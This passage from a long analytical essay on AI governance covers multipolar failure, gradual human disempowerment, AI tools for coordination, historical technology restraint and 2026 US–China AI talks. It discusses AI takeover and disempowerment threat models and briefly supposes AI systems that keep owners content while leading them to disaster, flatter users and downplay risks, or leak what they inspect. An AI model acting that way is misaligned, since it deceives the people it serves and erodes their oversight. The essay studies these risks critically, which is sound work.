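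The stories show that institutions could fail in this way, but not how likely that is. At the time, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct this century after two or more cultures gradually gave up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance that a single AI system or group would take over the world.

### Would aligned assistants warn their owners in time?

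Christiano thought the story was about misaligned AI. If the automated companies really served their shareholders, he asked, why wouldn't an AI chief executive warn the board that everyone was heading for disaster? Critch replied that the board would have told it to check in less and then not at all, because each meeting slows the company down, even though the directors wish that all companies would slow down together. The AI follows its instructions while drifting away from what the directors want. Christiano replied that an AI that kept its owners happy from day to day while leading them to their deaths was a perfect example of what alignment research is trying to prevent.

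Part of this disagreement is about words, because Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and Christiano was asking whether a system would betray its owners. They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to protect human interests, which Christiano thought was very little. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on making its owners' lives better. In a simple model where a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of income it reinvests, that company grows about 6,900-fold while the economy grows 10,000-fold. Its share of the economy falls by about a third, though Christiano's rough estimate was a half. If it reinvested only 25%, roughly the world's savings rate at the time, it would grow just tenfold and its share would fall to about a thousandth of its original size.

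Critch thought that failures to coordinate would make human interests harder to protect. The easiest way for a company to stay influential may be to copy its most ruthless competitors or invest in them, which makes them stronger. Christiano asked several times for a concrete example of how the ruthless parts of rival companies would come to cooperate with one another better than the companies themselves do. Critch said he would try to clear up the confusion in a later post. Christiano's argument was stronger on this point.

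Shulman argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, because the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced about 40% of the world's output and an even larger share of its AI and computing. He said honest AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that the current course would kill them and their families. He expected the leaders to respond as they had to nuclear weapons, rather than as they have to climate change. He still thought America and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but he believed that AI systems that reliably tried to help their owners would remove most of the danger. Another participant replied that leaders might hand military decisions to an AI that was honest but worse at avoiding war than they thought.

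In the race between two developers described earlier, Shulman's argument applies if both underestimate their own losses from a disaster, because honest AI advisers could correct the mistake. But if each developer really does benefit from going fast, honest advice would confirm this, and any deal the advisers suggested would still need enforcement. Alignment therefore helps institutions notice a danger, but agreeing on a limit and enforcing it can require the tools that Critch wants.

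Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disputed the idea that the two kinds of work are separate. He expected most governance demands to be for AI with some vaguely defined property, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, developers have to work out which behaviour counts, train the AI to behave that way, and make sure it still does in new situations. Alignment researchers already study the last two steps. Shah expected this approach to ensure within ten years that AI systems almost never deceived people into thinking they were human. He was also more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope. Another reader suggested that better alignment methods could make it legitimate to demand that companies not sell AI that does things nobody wants.

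Critch replied that alignment research may mostly bring release dates forward. If a company releases a system as soon as it is reliable enough to sell, a better alignment method lets the company release it sooner and leaves governments less time to negotiate treaties. Christiano expected companies to use some of the improvement to make systems more reliable, because they care about several qualities at once. Both effects are plausible, and neither Critch nor Christiano offered data on which is larger.

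Some researchers have since treated interactions among many AI systems as their own field of study. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses real-world examples and experiments to argue that groups of AI systems pose distinct problems for safety and governance.

### Using AI to strengthen institutions

Critch wanted people to prepare methods for governing AI. A newer proposal is to build AI tools that make institutions better at their work. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up tools that help people to understand dangers, coordinate and carry out solutions. The nonprofit followed it in February 2026 with *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series meant to encourage people to build such tools. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds that a secure AI could let people share sensitive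 information with an intermediary without fear that it would spread. Each tool would mainly serve one of the four abilities that self-governance requires:

| Tool | What it would do | Ability it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting systems | Predict new technologies and their consequences, with a record good enough for rivals to trust | Noticing a danger |
| Automated fact-checkers | Show people which claims, and which other AI systems, are reliable | Noticing a danger |
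| Negotiation assistants | Search many possible agreements and estimate how each coalition would see them | Agreeing on a response |
| Confidential intermediaries | Use each side's private information to find a deal, without revealing it to the other | Agreeing on a response |
| Treaty inspectors | Check compliance without leaking secrets, and perhaps enforce some terms | Making it stick |
| Privacy-preserving monitors | Detect weapons-building or dangerous uses of AI while keeping other activity private | Making it stick |
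| Self-updating strategy databases | Trace what each new fact changes and flag plans that need rethinking | Correcting mistakes |

A confidential intermediary could help when both sides are hiding how far they would go. Suppose two AI companies are discussing a pause. One would accept up to six months, and the other would sign only if the pause lasted at least three. Each hides its limit to get better terms, so they may give up even though any length from three to six months would suit both. An AI that knew both limits could propose four and a half months without revealing either. However, each company could also lie to the AI to get a better result, and if both lied enough, the AI would find no deal. Researchers in computational social choice study how to design rules that reduce what people gain by lying.

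An AI inspector could read a country's records and report only whether that country had broken a treaty, which might persuade governments to open data centres that they would never show to a human inspector. But both sides would have to be sure that nobody had trained the AI to favour one of them or to leak what it saw, so a reliable AI inspector depends on progress in alignment. Monitoring tools also don't create the political will for a treaty.

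Forethought thinks companies will build many of these tools anyway, and that extra effort might bring some forward by only weeks or months, though it might bring less profitable ones forward by years. Small gains could still matter if they change the order in which abilities arrive. For instance, countries could use a way to check compliance with a training limit if it arrives before dangerous systems exist, but a few months afterwards might be too late. People can speed up the tools by collecting training examples, designing tests of how well a tool performs, persuading companies to devote computing power to them, and preparing institutions to adopt them. One group can do much of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology more often requires consensus. For that reason, and because few people were doing the work, Forethought suggested in 2025 that perhaps 30%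 of people working on existential risk should already be doing it.

Some of the tools could make the problem worse. Forethought warned that better coordination could also help a small group seize power and keep it. Tools for making binding commitments could let a country threaten harm so credibly that others had to give in, and rivals might race to make such threats first. In one of Critch's stories, two countries set up AI systems to detect attacks and promise total retaliation, and a single malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Leaving the final decision to people doesn't prevent the war, because the faulty system misinforms them. People might also use commitment tools to make a choice permanent before they understood it well enough.

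## The view that institutions will stop serving people

Better tools would make institutions more capable, but wouldn't determine whose interests they serve. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, including Critch's collaborator David Krueger, argued that governments, companies and cultures could gradually stop serving human interests even if no AI rebels and nobody stages a coup. They called this gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation these systems depend on.

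### Why institutions have needed people

People control institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. Kulveit and his co-authors think people also control them less visibly, because institutions can't run without people. An employer who treats staff badly enough loses them. A ruler needs soldiers who will fight and clerks who will turn up, and a government that ruins its citizens collects less tax. Culture has faced a similar limit, because a belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children would have died out with them.

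AI could end this dependence without anyone repealing a law. If machines do the work, fight the wars and make the films, an institution can neglect people and lose little. Voting would probably weaken as well, since governments listen to voters partly because they need people's work. Citizens can strike, and a government that plans to ignore an election needs officials and police who will go along with it.

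### From wages to votes

Governments rely largely on taxes on workers' income. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), tax makes up about a third of the cost of employing someone, and when an AI agent takes over the job, that value becomes profit, which governments tax far less. Suppose an employer spends $90,000 a year on a worker, of which $30,000 is tax, and an AI then does the job for almost nothing. A 20% tax on the extra $90,000 of profit brings in $18,000. If the company can book the profit abroad, its own government may get nothing.

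The government could make up the difference by taxing capital more heavily, but much of the money would then come from a few companies. Schools and clinics partly pay for themselves today, because healthy and educated workers pay more tax. Once that stops, a finance minister who needs revenue has more reason to build power stations for data centres than to fund schools and clinics.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue, and recommends taxing AI use now, while politicians still have a reason to do it. The paper goes too far when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since the Saudi and Omani governments have spent a good deal of oil money on their citizens. But Saudis and Omanis can't vote their rulers out, so they depend on their rulers' goodwill.

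Norway is a more hopeful case. Its $2 trillion of oil money pays for about a quarter of government spending, and the country is still a democracy. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by one of Kulveit's co-authors, lists signs that the wealth may be doing harm, such as high sick leave and slow productivity growth. None of them suggests that Norwegian politicians have stopped listening to voters. However, Norwegians were voting long before the country found oil, and their taxes still pay for most of the rest of the budget.

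The government's own staff matter too. Casper expected members of an institution to refuse or leak if it threatened their own interests, but automated police and clerks would do neither unless somebody designed them to. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that Kulveit and his co-authors assume security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution.

Elections could continue even then. Politicians would still want votes, and a majority could still vote for a share of AI profits. Kulveit and his co-authors expect the vote to matter less because politicians will rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them, and because governments will have less to lose by disappointing their citizens. There is less evidence for this step than for the earlier ones. A government that cares less about voters could still be voted out, as long as somebody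 enforces the result.

### How one loss blocks the repair of another

People could probably make up for a single loss of influence. If they lost their wages, for instance, they could vote for payments from the state. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that people will lose influence in several parts of society at once, and that each loss will take away the usual remedy for another.

| What people lose | How they might repair it | What could stop them |
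|---|---|---|
| Wages | Vote to tax AI companies and share the money | The companies pay for campaigns, and the treasury needs them to grow |
| Influence over the government | Strike, protest or persuade other voters | Employers don't need the strikers, and AI produces most of what voters read |
| Control of culture | Pay for work that people make, or regulate what AI produces | People have less money, and politicians have less reason to help |

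The AI industry is already spending money to gain political influence. The *Roundup* reports that OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were putting $100 million into lobbying. Its author had often used AI lobbyists as an example of how disempowerment might begin, but concluded that it would probably start with people acting for their own reasons.

A disempowered public might face a tax office that never makes a mistake and a parliament that passes well-drafted laws quickly. These institutions wouldn't be stuck in Yudkowsky's sense, since he complains of organisations that do their jobs badly and can't change. The companies in Critch's multipolar failure also run extremely well. Kulveit illustrates the loss of control with Britain's tax authority, which collects customs in the king's name, as its predecessors did from about the thirteenth century, although the king no longer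 has much say over the taxes or the spending.

Remedies for stuck institutions may therefore do little to keep them serving people. A treaty can help governments act together, and better forecasts can help them notice dangers, but neither gives citizens more influence over how governments use these abilities.

### The policy myopia model

People might still repair these losses if they kept the skills to run things themselves. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to show with equations how they could lose those skills. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slow, hidden risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that choose what officials see favour whatever attracts attention. Officials spend their time on the latest emergency, experts in prevention leave or join the emergency work, and the AI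 makes more of the decisions. As officials lose practice, they delegate even more to the AI.

The model has three main variables:

- C is human capacity, or how well an institution's people can challenge and change what the AI recommends.
- D is delegation, the share of decisions about resources that nobody deliberates over.
- S is salience, or how strongly AI amplifies attention-grabbing events.

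Delegation rises when salience rises or capacity falls. Capacity then changes each year like this:

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if people don't use their capacity)

If the AI decides everything and people never use their own judgement, capacity shrinks by 17% a year, to about 6% of its starting level after 15 years and 2% after 20. Sahoo puts the point at which the loss becomes irreversible at around 15 to 20 years. After that, rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than continuing to use the AI that no institution would choose to do it. In Sahoo's simulation, common safeguards, such as a formal register for challenging the AI's decisions, delay this point to around 25 years but don't prevent it.

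Most of this follows from how Sahoo wrote the equation, which has no term for hiring, training or practice, so capacity can never rise. It stays level only if an institution delegates nothing and keeps using its skills. A government that always delegated 1% of its decisions and used its own judgement on the rest would still lose half its capacity, but only after about 870 years.

Sahoo's tests of slower and faster rates of loss could not have changed the ending, because every test kept both rates above zero and left out recovery. The tests moved the threshold to between 8 and 50 years, and Sahoo took the unchanged ending as a sign that the result was robust. Sahoo also didn't derive the threshold from the equation, which works the same way above and below it. The claim that nobody would pay to rebuild is a separate assumption about budgets.

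The result changes if training restores a tenth of the missing capacity each year. Even at the maximum loss of 17%, capacity then settles at about 37% of its original level. If the institution delegates half its decisions but keeps its skills in use, capacity settles at about 71%. Whether people could still take back control at those levels depends on a threshold that nobody has measured.

The evidence behind the model is also shaky. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those figures can't both be right, because $150 billion was only about 5% of the nearly $3 trillion the government spent in 2007. The shift also happened without AI making the decisions. Sahoo bases the rate at which unused skills fade partly on a paper titled "No temporal decay..." about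 remembering words for a few seconds.

The idea that people lose skills they stop using is still plausible. Sahoo suggests ways to test it in real institutions, such as recording how often officials challenge an AI's recommendations.

### Good results, weaker judgement

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) describes "capacity dissolution", in which an institution keeps producing good work with AI while its people and the public lose the ability to explain, challenge or change that work. People could easily miss this loss because the work would look better than before. To show that the problem doesn't depend on AI making mistakes, Yao imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once somebody has set the goal.

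For example, a public agency sends an applicant a clear and correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach knows the reasons for the rule. The agency may still have experts and a formal appeal process, but it has lost the everyday practice through which staff learned to ask whether the rule made sense. This differs from ordinary loss of skill, which is often harmless, as with most people's inability to navigate by the stars.

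Yao lists five abilities that people need to keep: setting goals, giving reasons, challenging decisions, refusing or redesigning a system, and taking part in the work through which people learn judgement. More reliable AI could make these abilities harder to keep, since each success gives people less reason to practise. Yao's argument is conceptual and contains no measurements. Yao recommends that institutions keep giving newcomers hard cases and give experienced staff time to review borderline ones.

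Employers have a reason to ignore this advice. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms and governments save money immediately by replacing staff but notice the lost skills only later, when they may be unable to turn the AI off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that an organisation can keep the legal right to stop a system, and physical access to it, but have no other way of doing the work. This isn't inevitable, because backup systems, staff who keep their expertise and rehearsed handovers all make it easier to stop using the AI.

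The shift may begin before AI can replace people entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of a person and an AI. If the person in such a team mostly passes on the AI's judgements, and the team still outperforms people working alone, more and more work will reflect values that nobody chose.

Moon and Boudreaux's RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), proposes a way to measure such shifts, based on which groups can settle a decision by agreeing. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can do this, so there are ten such groups of three. If an AI takes one seat, only four of the ten groups consist entirely of people. If AIs take two seats, only one group does. If they take three, they can outvote the people. People also lose influence if the committee gets smaller, or if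 an AI chooses which options the members see.

Moon and Boudreaux, unlike Sahoo, treat recovery as something to test, and advise organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. At the extreme of their model, a single group, either AI systems or a few people, settles every question.

### AI or a few people

Davidson, who also criticised Plan A, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that most people might stop earning wages, but points out that the income from AI would go to the AI's owners, who are people. He guessed that if researchers solve alignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than a tiny group ending up with nearly all of it, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

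A state that serves a few dozen owners has stopped serving most citizens. Much of the original worry therefore remains despite Davidson's objection. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because a small group that holds power may try to keep it, and people would then need defences against that group as well as against drift.

Wages may also last longer than the argument assumes. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds, in an economic model, that workers' income need not disappear even as the share of tasks that require people approaches zero. If workers' share of all income fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew twentyfold, they would earn twice as much in total. But a government that taxed all income at the same rate would then get only 6% of that revenue from workers, so they could matter much less to the state even though they earned more.

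Owning shares may not protect people who have no wages, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry, and in a fully automated economy almost everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Davidson also doubts that the elite itself could lose power. Like Shulman, he expects truthful AI to warn leaders in time, and he thinks the few dozen people who run the main countries and AI companies should be able to reach an agreement. Kulveit replied that the head of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. If the American government's AI serves the state as a whole, presidents may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship.

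One reader made a good objection to Kulveit's comparison with the British monarchy by pointing out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining power with those examples in mind. If that history is any guide, rulers would notice that they were losing power and fight to keep it.

### Whether aligned AI would protect everyone else

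Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might govern better. Albania took a small step in this direction in 2025, when it appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. It hopes Diella will gradually take over public contracts and so reduce corruption. If this works, Albanians will be better off, and replacing Diella with corrupt officials would be a poor way to defend human influence. But Albanians would still need a way to remove Diella if it began to favour the wrong companies.

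*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* argues that people could lose power even if they could switch AI off and it broadly did what its principals wanted. The principals include the people with access to the off switch. Most citizens could not switch off a government's or large company's AI, so even a perfectly obedient system might do nothing for them. A personal AI could warn them that they were losing influence, but they would still need some power to act on the warning.

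People might also prefer not to hear the truth. Making the best case he could for the view he was criticising, Davidson imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their products. Customers like AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies sell it. People who insist on the truth tend to use less AI and start fewer companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI researchers would be working on the problem.

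He also suggested leaving much of the work until later, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. This is good advice if lost skills and influence can recover, but dangerous otherwise. Their recovery rate would therefore be one of the most useful things to measure, and Sahoo's equation leaves it out.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the argument includes only processes that make things worse. It mostly leaves out people who fight back, and he thinks their resistance makes a smooth slide unlikely. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. American film and television writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers at risk this time are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also doubts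 that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, since the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies.

These examples suggest that people would fight back, but not that they would win. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers' strike put pressure on studios because the studios needed writers, and AI may remove that need. Resistance is therefore likely to work better early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting. Jedlička also warns that the conflict itself could do great damage, perhaps before AI is advanced enough to disempower anyone.

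### How well institutions serve people now

Kulveit and his co-authors start from the claim that institutions are fairly well aligned with people today, though not necessarily just. Even that may be too generous. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interest groups, the citizens generally lost. Rich and middle-income Americans agreed on most of those questions, so the finding covers a minority of cases, but those are the cases that reveal who has power.

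If institutions already serve a minority, people have less to lose from AI, but also less power to defend what they have. This would also weaken the theory, because it would mean institutions can need people and still serve them badly. Slave plantations, for example, depended completely on their workers. Workers' lives often improved because of organisation, law and the vote, and some of those might outlast the need for labour. Norway's example supports this, though its government has never had to manage without its workers.

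## Have rivals ever held back a technology they wanted?

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both require rivals to delay something that each of them wants. Katja Grace, who helped found the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the world leaves many valuable technologies alone. She was replying to the common view that somebody always builds a technology that brings money or power, so whoever holds back just loses. She listed technologies that people had pursued much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. One is genetic engineering of humans, which could make a country more competitive. Hardly any country attempts it, and countries reached that result without negotiating. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, China put him in prison.

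Grace also thinks people overrate economic pressure. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She adds that nobody has a reason to build an AI that would probably destroy its makers, except by mistake. This is the case in the race between two developers where the loss is so large that both are careful.

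Many of her examples involve no rival, though. If American regulators delay a vaccine, no other country gains a military advantage. The cases most relevant to AI are those where someone could gain by cheating while others held back.

### Five attempts at restraint

| Case | Reason to cheat | How visible cheating was | What enforced the rule | Time to agree | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
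| Ozone treaty | Cheap gases for fridges, foams and sprays | High, because air samples reveal emissions | Trade bans on outsiders, and payments to poorer countries | 13 years from the first warning (1974–1987) | Countries phased out about 99% of the banned substances |
| Biological weapons | Small for America, larger for a Soviet Union that suspected America of cheating | Very low | Almost nothing | 3 years from America's decision to stop (1969–1972) | The Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
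| Nuclear non-proliferation | Very large | Fairly high | Inspections, sanctions, American pressure and sometimes bombs | 10 years from the first UN proposal (1958–1968) | 9 countries have the weapons |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific credit, later profit | Moderate, because scientists publish | Loss of grants, and colleagues' disapproval | 2 years (1974–1976) | Well, until scientists decided the risk was low |
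| Gain-of-function research | Scientific credit, and possible help with vaccines | Low | Conditions on American grants | 13 years to an American order, with no treaty | Poorly |

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, is the greatest success, but its members gave up little. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that the treaty would bring America benefits of about $3.6 trillion, at a cost of about $21 billion. Even if every other country had done nothing, America would have gained about $1.4 trillion by cutting its own use, so it had no reason to cheat. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. This fits Critch's argument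 that a rule is easier to pass when people are close to being able to obey it. Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Others traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Biological weapons had none of these advantages. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In the collection *Elites and AI*, Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, calls this "a shining example of relinquishment". He explains that the weapons would have taken enormous effort to develop, and terrorists or hostile states could then have copied them easily. America also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little.

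The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the weapons but provided no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its scientists defected in 1989. A ban on AI research would be similarly hard to check.

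Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence that countries will give up something they badly want. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do now. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered. Only ten countries have built their own bombs, the current nine and South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal, so about 70% of those programmes never produced one.

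Much of this restraint came from pressure by stronger countries. America made South Korea and Taiwan stop developing nuclear weapons by threatening to withdraw support they needed for their defence. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The non-proliferation treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, so it is better evidence that America and China could keep others from building dangerous AI than that they would hold back themselves. The superpowers did sometimes restrain each other. In 1972 they agreed to limit the missile defences both had been building, and satellites let each side check on the other. That treaty lasted until America withdrew in 2002.

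The biologists who paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, acted before anyone had been hurt. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and apparently they all did. Seven months later about 150 scientists, some of them Soviet, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned the precautions into guidelines in 1976. Martin Cline lost several grants after he tried an unapproved gene treatment on two patients in 1980. Companies generally followed the guidelines too, although no law required it. But the pause delayed the scientists very little, and they loosened the rules within a few years, when the work proved safer than they had feared. Meanwhile, the Soviet weapons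 programme was using the new methods to make germs more dangerous.

### Why gain-of-function research was harder to stop

Virologists tried a similar pause after 2011, when two laboratories altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Leading flu researchers stopped such work in January 2012, expecting to pause for 60 days, and resumed it a year later. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the American government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. Officials later let 10 of the 21 affected projects continue, and they lifted the pause in 2017. A government panel then had to review risky proposals before they could be funded, but it saw only a handful because the funding agency decided which ones to send.

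Officials also struggled to say which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that a grant supporting work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside it, and critics have disputed that decision ever since. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* predicts the same difficulty with AI. A nuclear power plant under construction is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

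In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with poor oversight. He also suspended federal funding for such research in America until officials wrote a better policy. They had 120 days and missed the deadline. For research without federal funding, the order asked only for a strategy. Wentworth was therefore largely right about how governments had handled this case.

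Restraint was thus weakest where the motive to cheat was weakest, while countries that badly wanted nuclear weapons often did without them. These differences are better explained by whether powerful governments cared enough to enforce the rule and could see who broke it. The United States worked for decades to stop its own allies from getting nuclear weapons, but no government has made a comparable effort on gain-of-function research.

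### Cases that leave no trace

Famous examples leave out many cases of restraint because, as Maas points out, people remember new weapons and failed treaties better than weapons that nobody built. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. For example, America, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

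Such lists can also make restraint look more common than it is. Maas includes electric cars, which he says lost popularity in America because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. But petrol cars could also travel much further. Governments sometimes drop a weapon because it is too expensive or wouldn't work. Maas found real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion behind a few cases. He also thinks people at the time usually expected less restraint than there was.

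A list of arms treaties also leaves out failed attempts at restraint. In 1946 America offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and destroy its own bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. In 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised America not to develop the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead a few months later, and by 1955 both countries had tested one. Secret cheating can also make a failed treaty look successful. A historian writing in 1978 would probably have counted the biological weapons convention as a success, because the Soviet Union's violations were still secret.

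AI Impacts tried to avoid some of these problems by studying cases in which the technology was clearly valuable. It looked at three:

- **Geoengineering.** AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could stop global warming for $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Most climate scientists oppose even the research that would show whether it is safe.
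- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose.** These might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

The group found that strong social norms, backed by regulation, could hold back technologies worth billions or trillions of dollars. It also found that regulators are cautious partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. An AI regulator might have similar incentives.

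The group's biggest doubt was whether anyone in these cases could have collected the rewards. A drug company that released its vaccine a month earlier would have saved many lives but might not have earned much more. AI companies can sell what they build, so they have a stronger reason to resist restraint. Norms can also weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and several kinds of weapon as plausible cases not yet investigated, although these come closest to a rivalry between states.

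### What America and China have agreed

The rivalry between the United States and China over AI has so far led to talks but no limits. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. They went a little further in Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight, and says the two countries would exchange views on its risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published nearly the same text but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

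Both governments therefore put the dialogue and the channel in writing, but neither promised to limit anything. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump says America is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it leads China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half".

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected America and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That same week America tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American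 chips in other countries' data centres (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's official account, the two countries will cooperate more on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports, from China's state news agency, that Xi wanted them to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed to keep people involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and not to let it act alone in major military operations. That would have been the most important result of the talks, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained what counts as a major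 operation or how anyone would check compliance.

Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer promise in November 2024, when the White House recorded in writing that they had affirmed the need for people to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" in 2026 and then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Leaders who believe that will find it hard to accept a limit on training, although they may still agree on ways to avoid an accidental war.

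### A company that asked for limits

Companies can also restrain themselves by refusing some uses of their products. Anthropic asked the American government for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude, the company's AI, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

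Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

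The government can reasonably argue that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the country fights. But the designation also penalizes caution, the reverse of the fines for haste that could slow a race between developers. Any other developer considering similar limits has to expect the same penalty. Bessent's announcement in November also came close to what Anthropic had wanted on weapons. The Pentagon may not intend to let AI fight by itself, but officials seem more willing to announce a limit than to let anyone outside the government hold them to it.

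### Whether it takes a crisis

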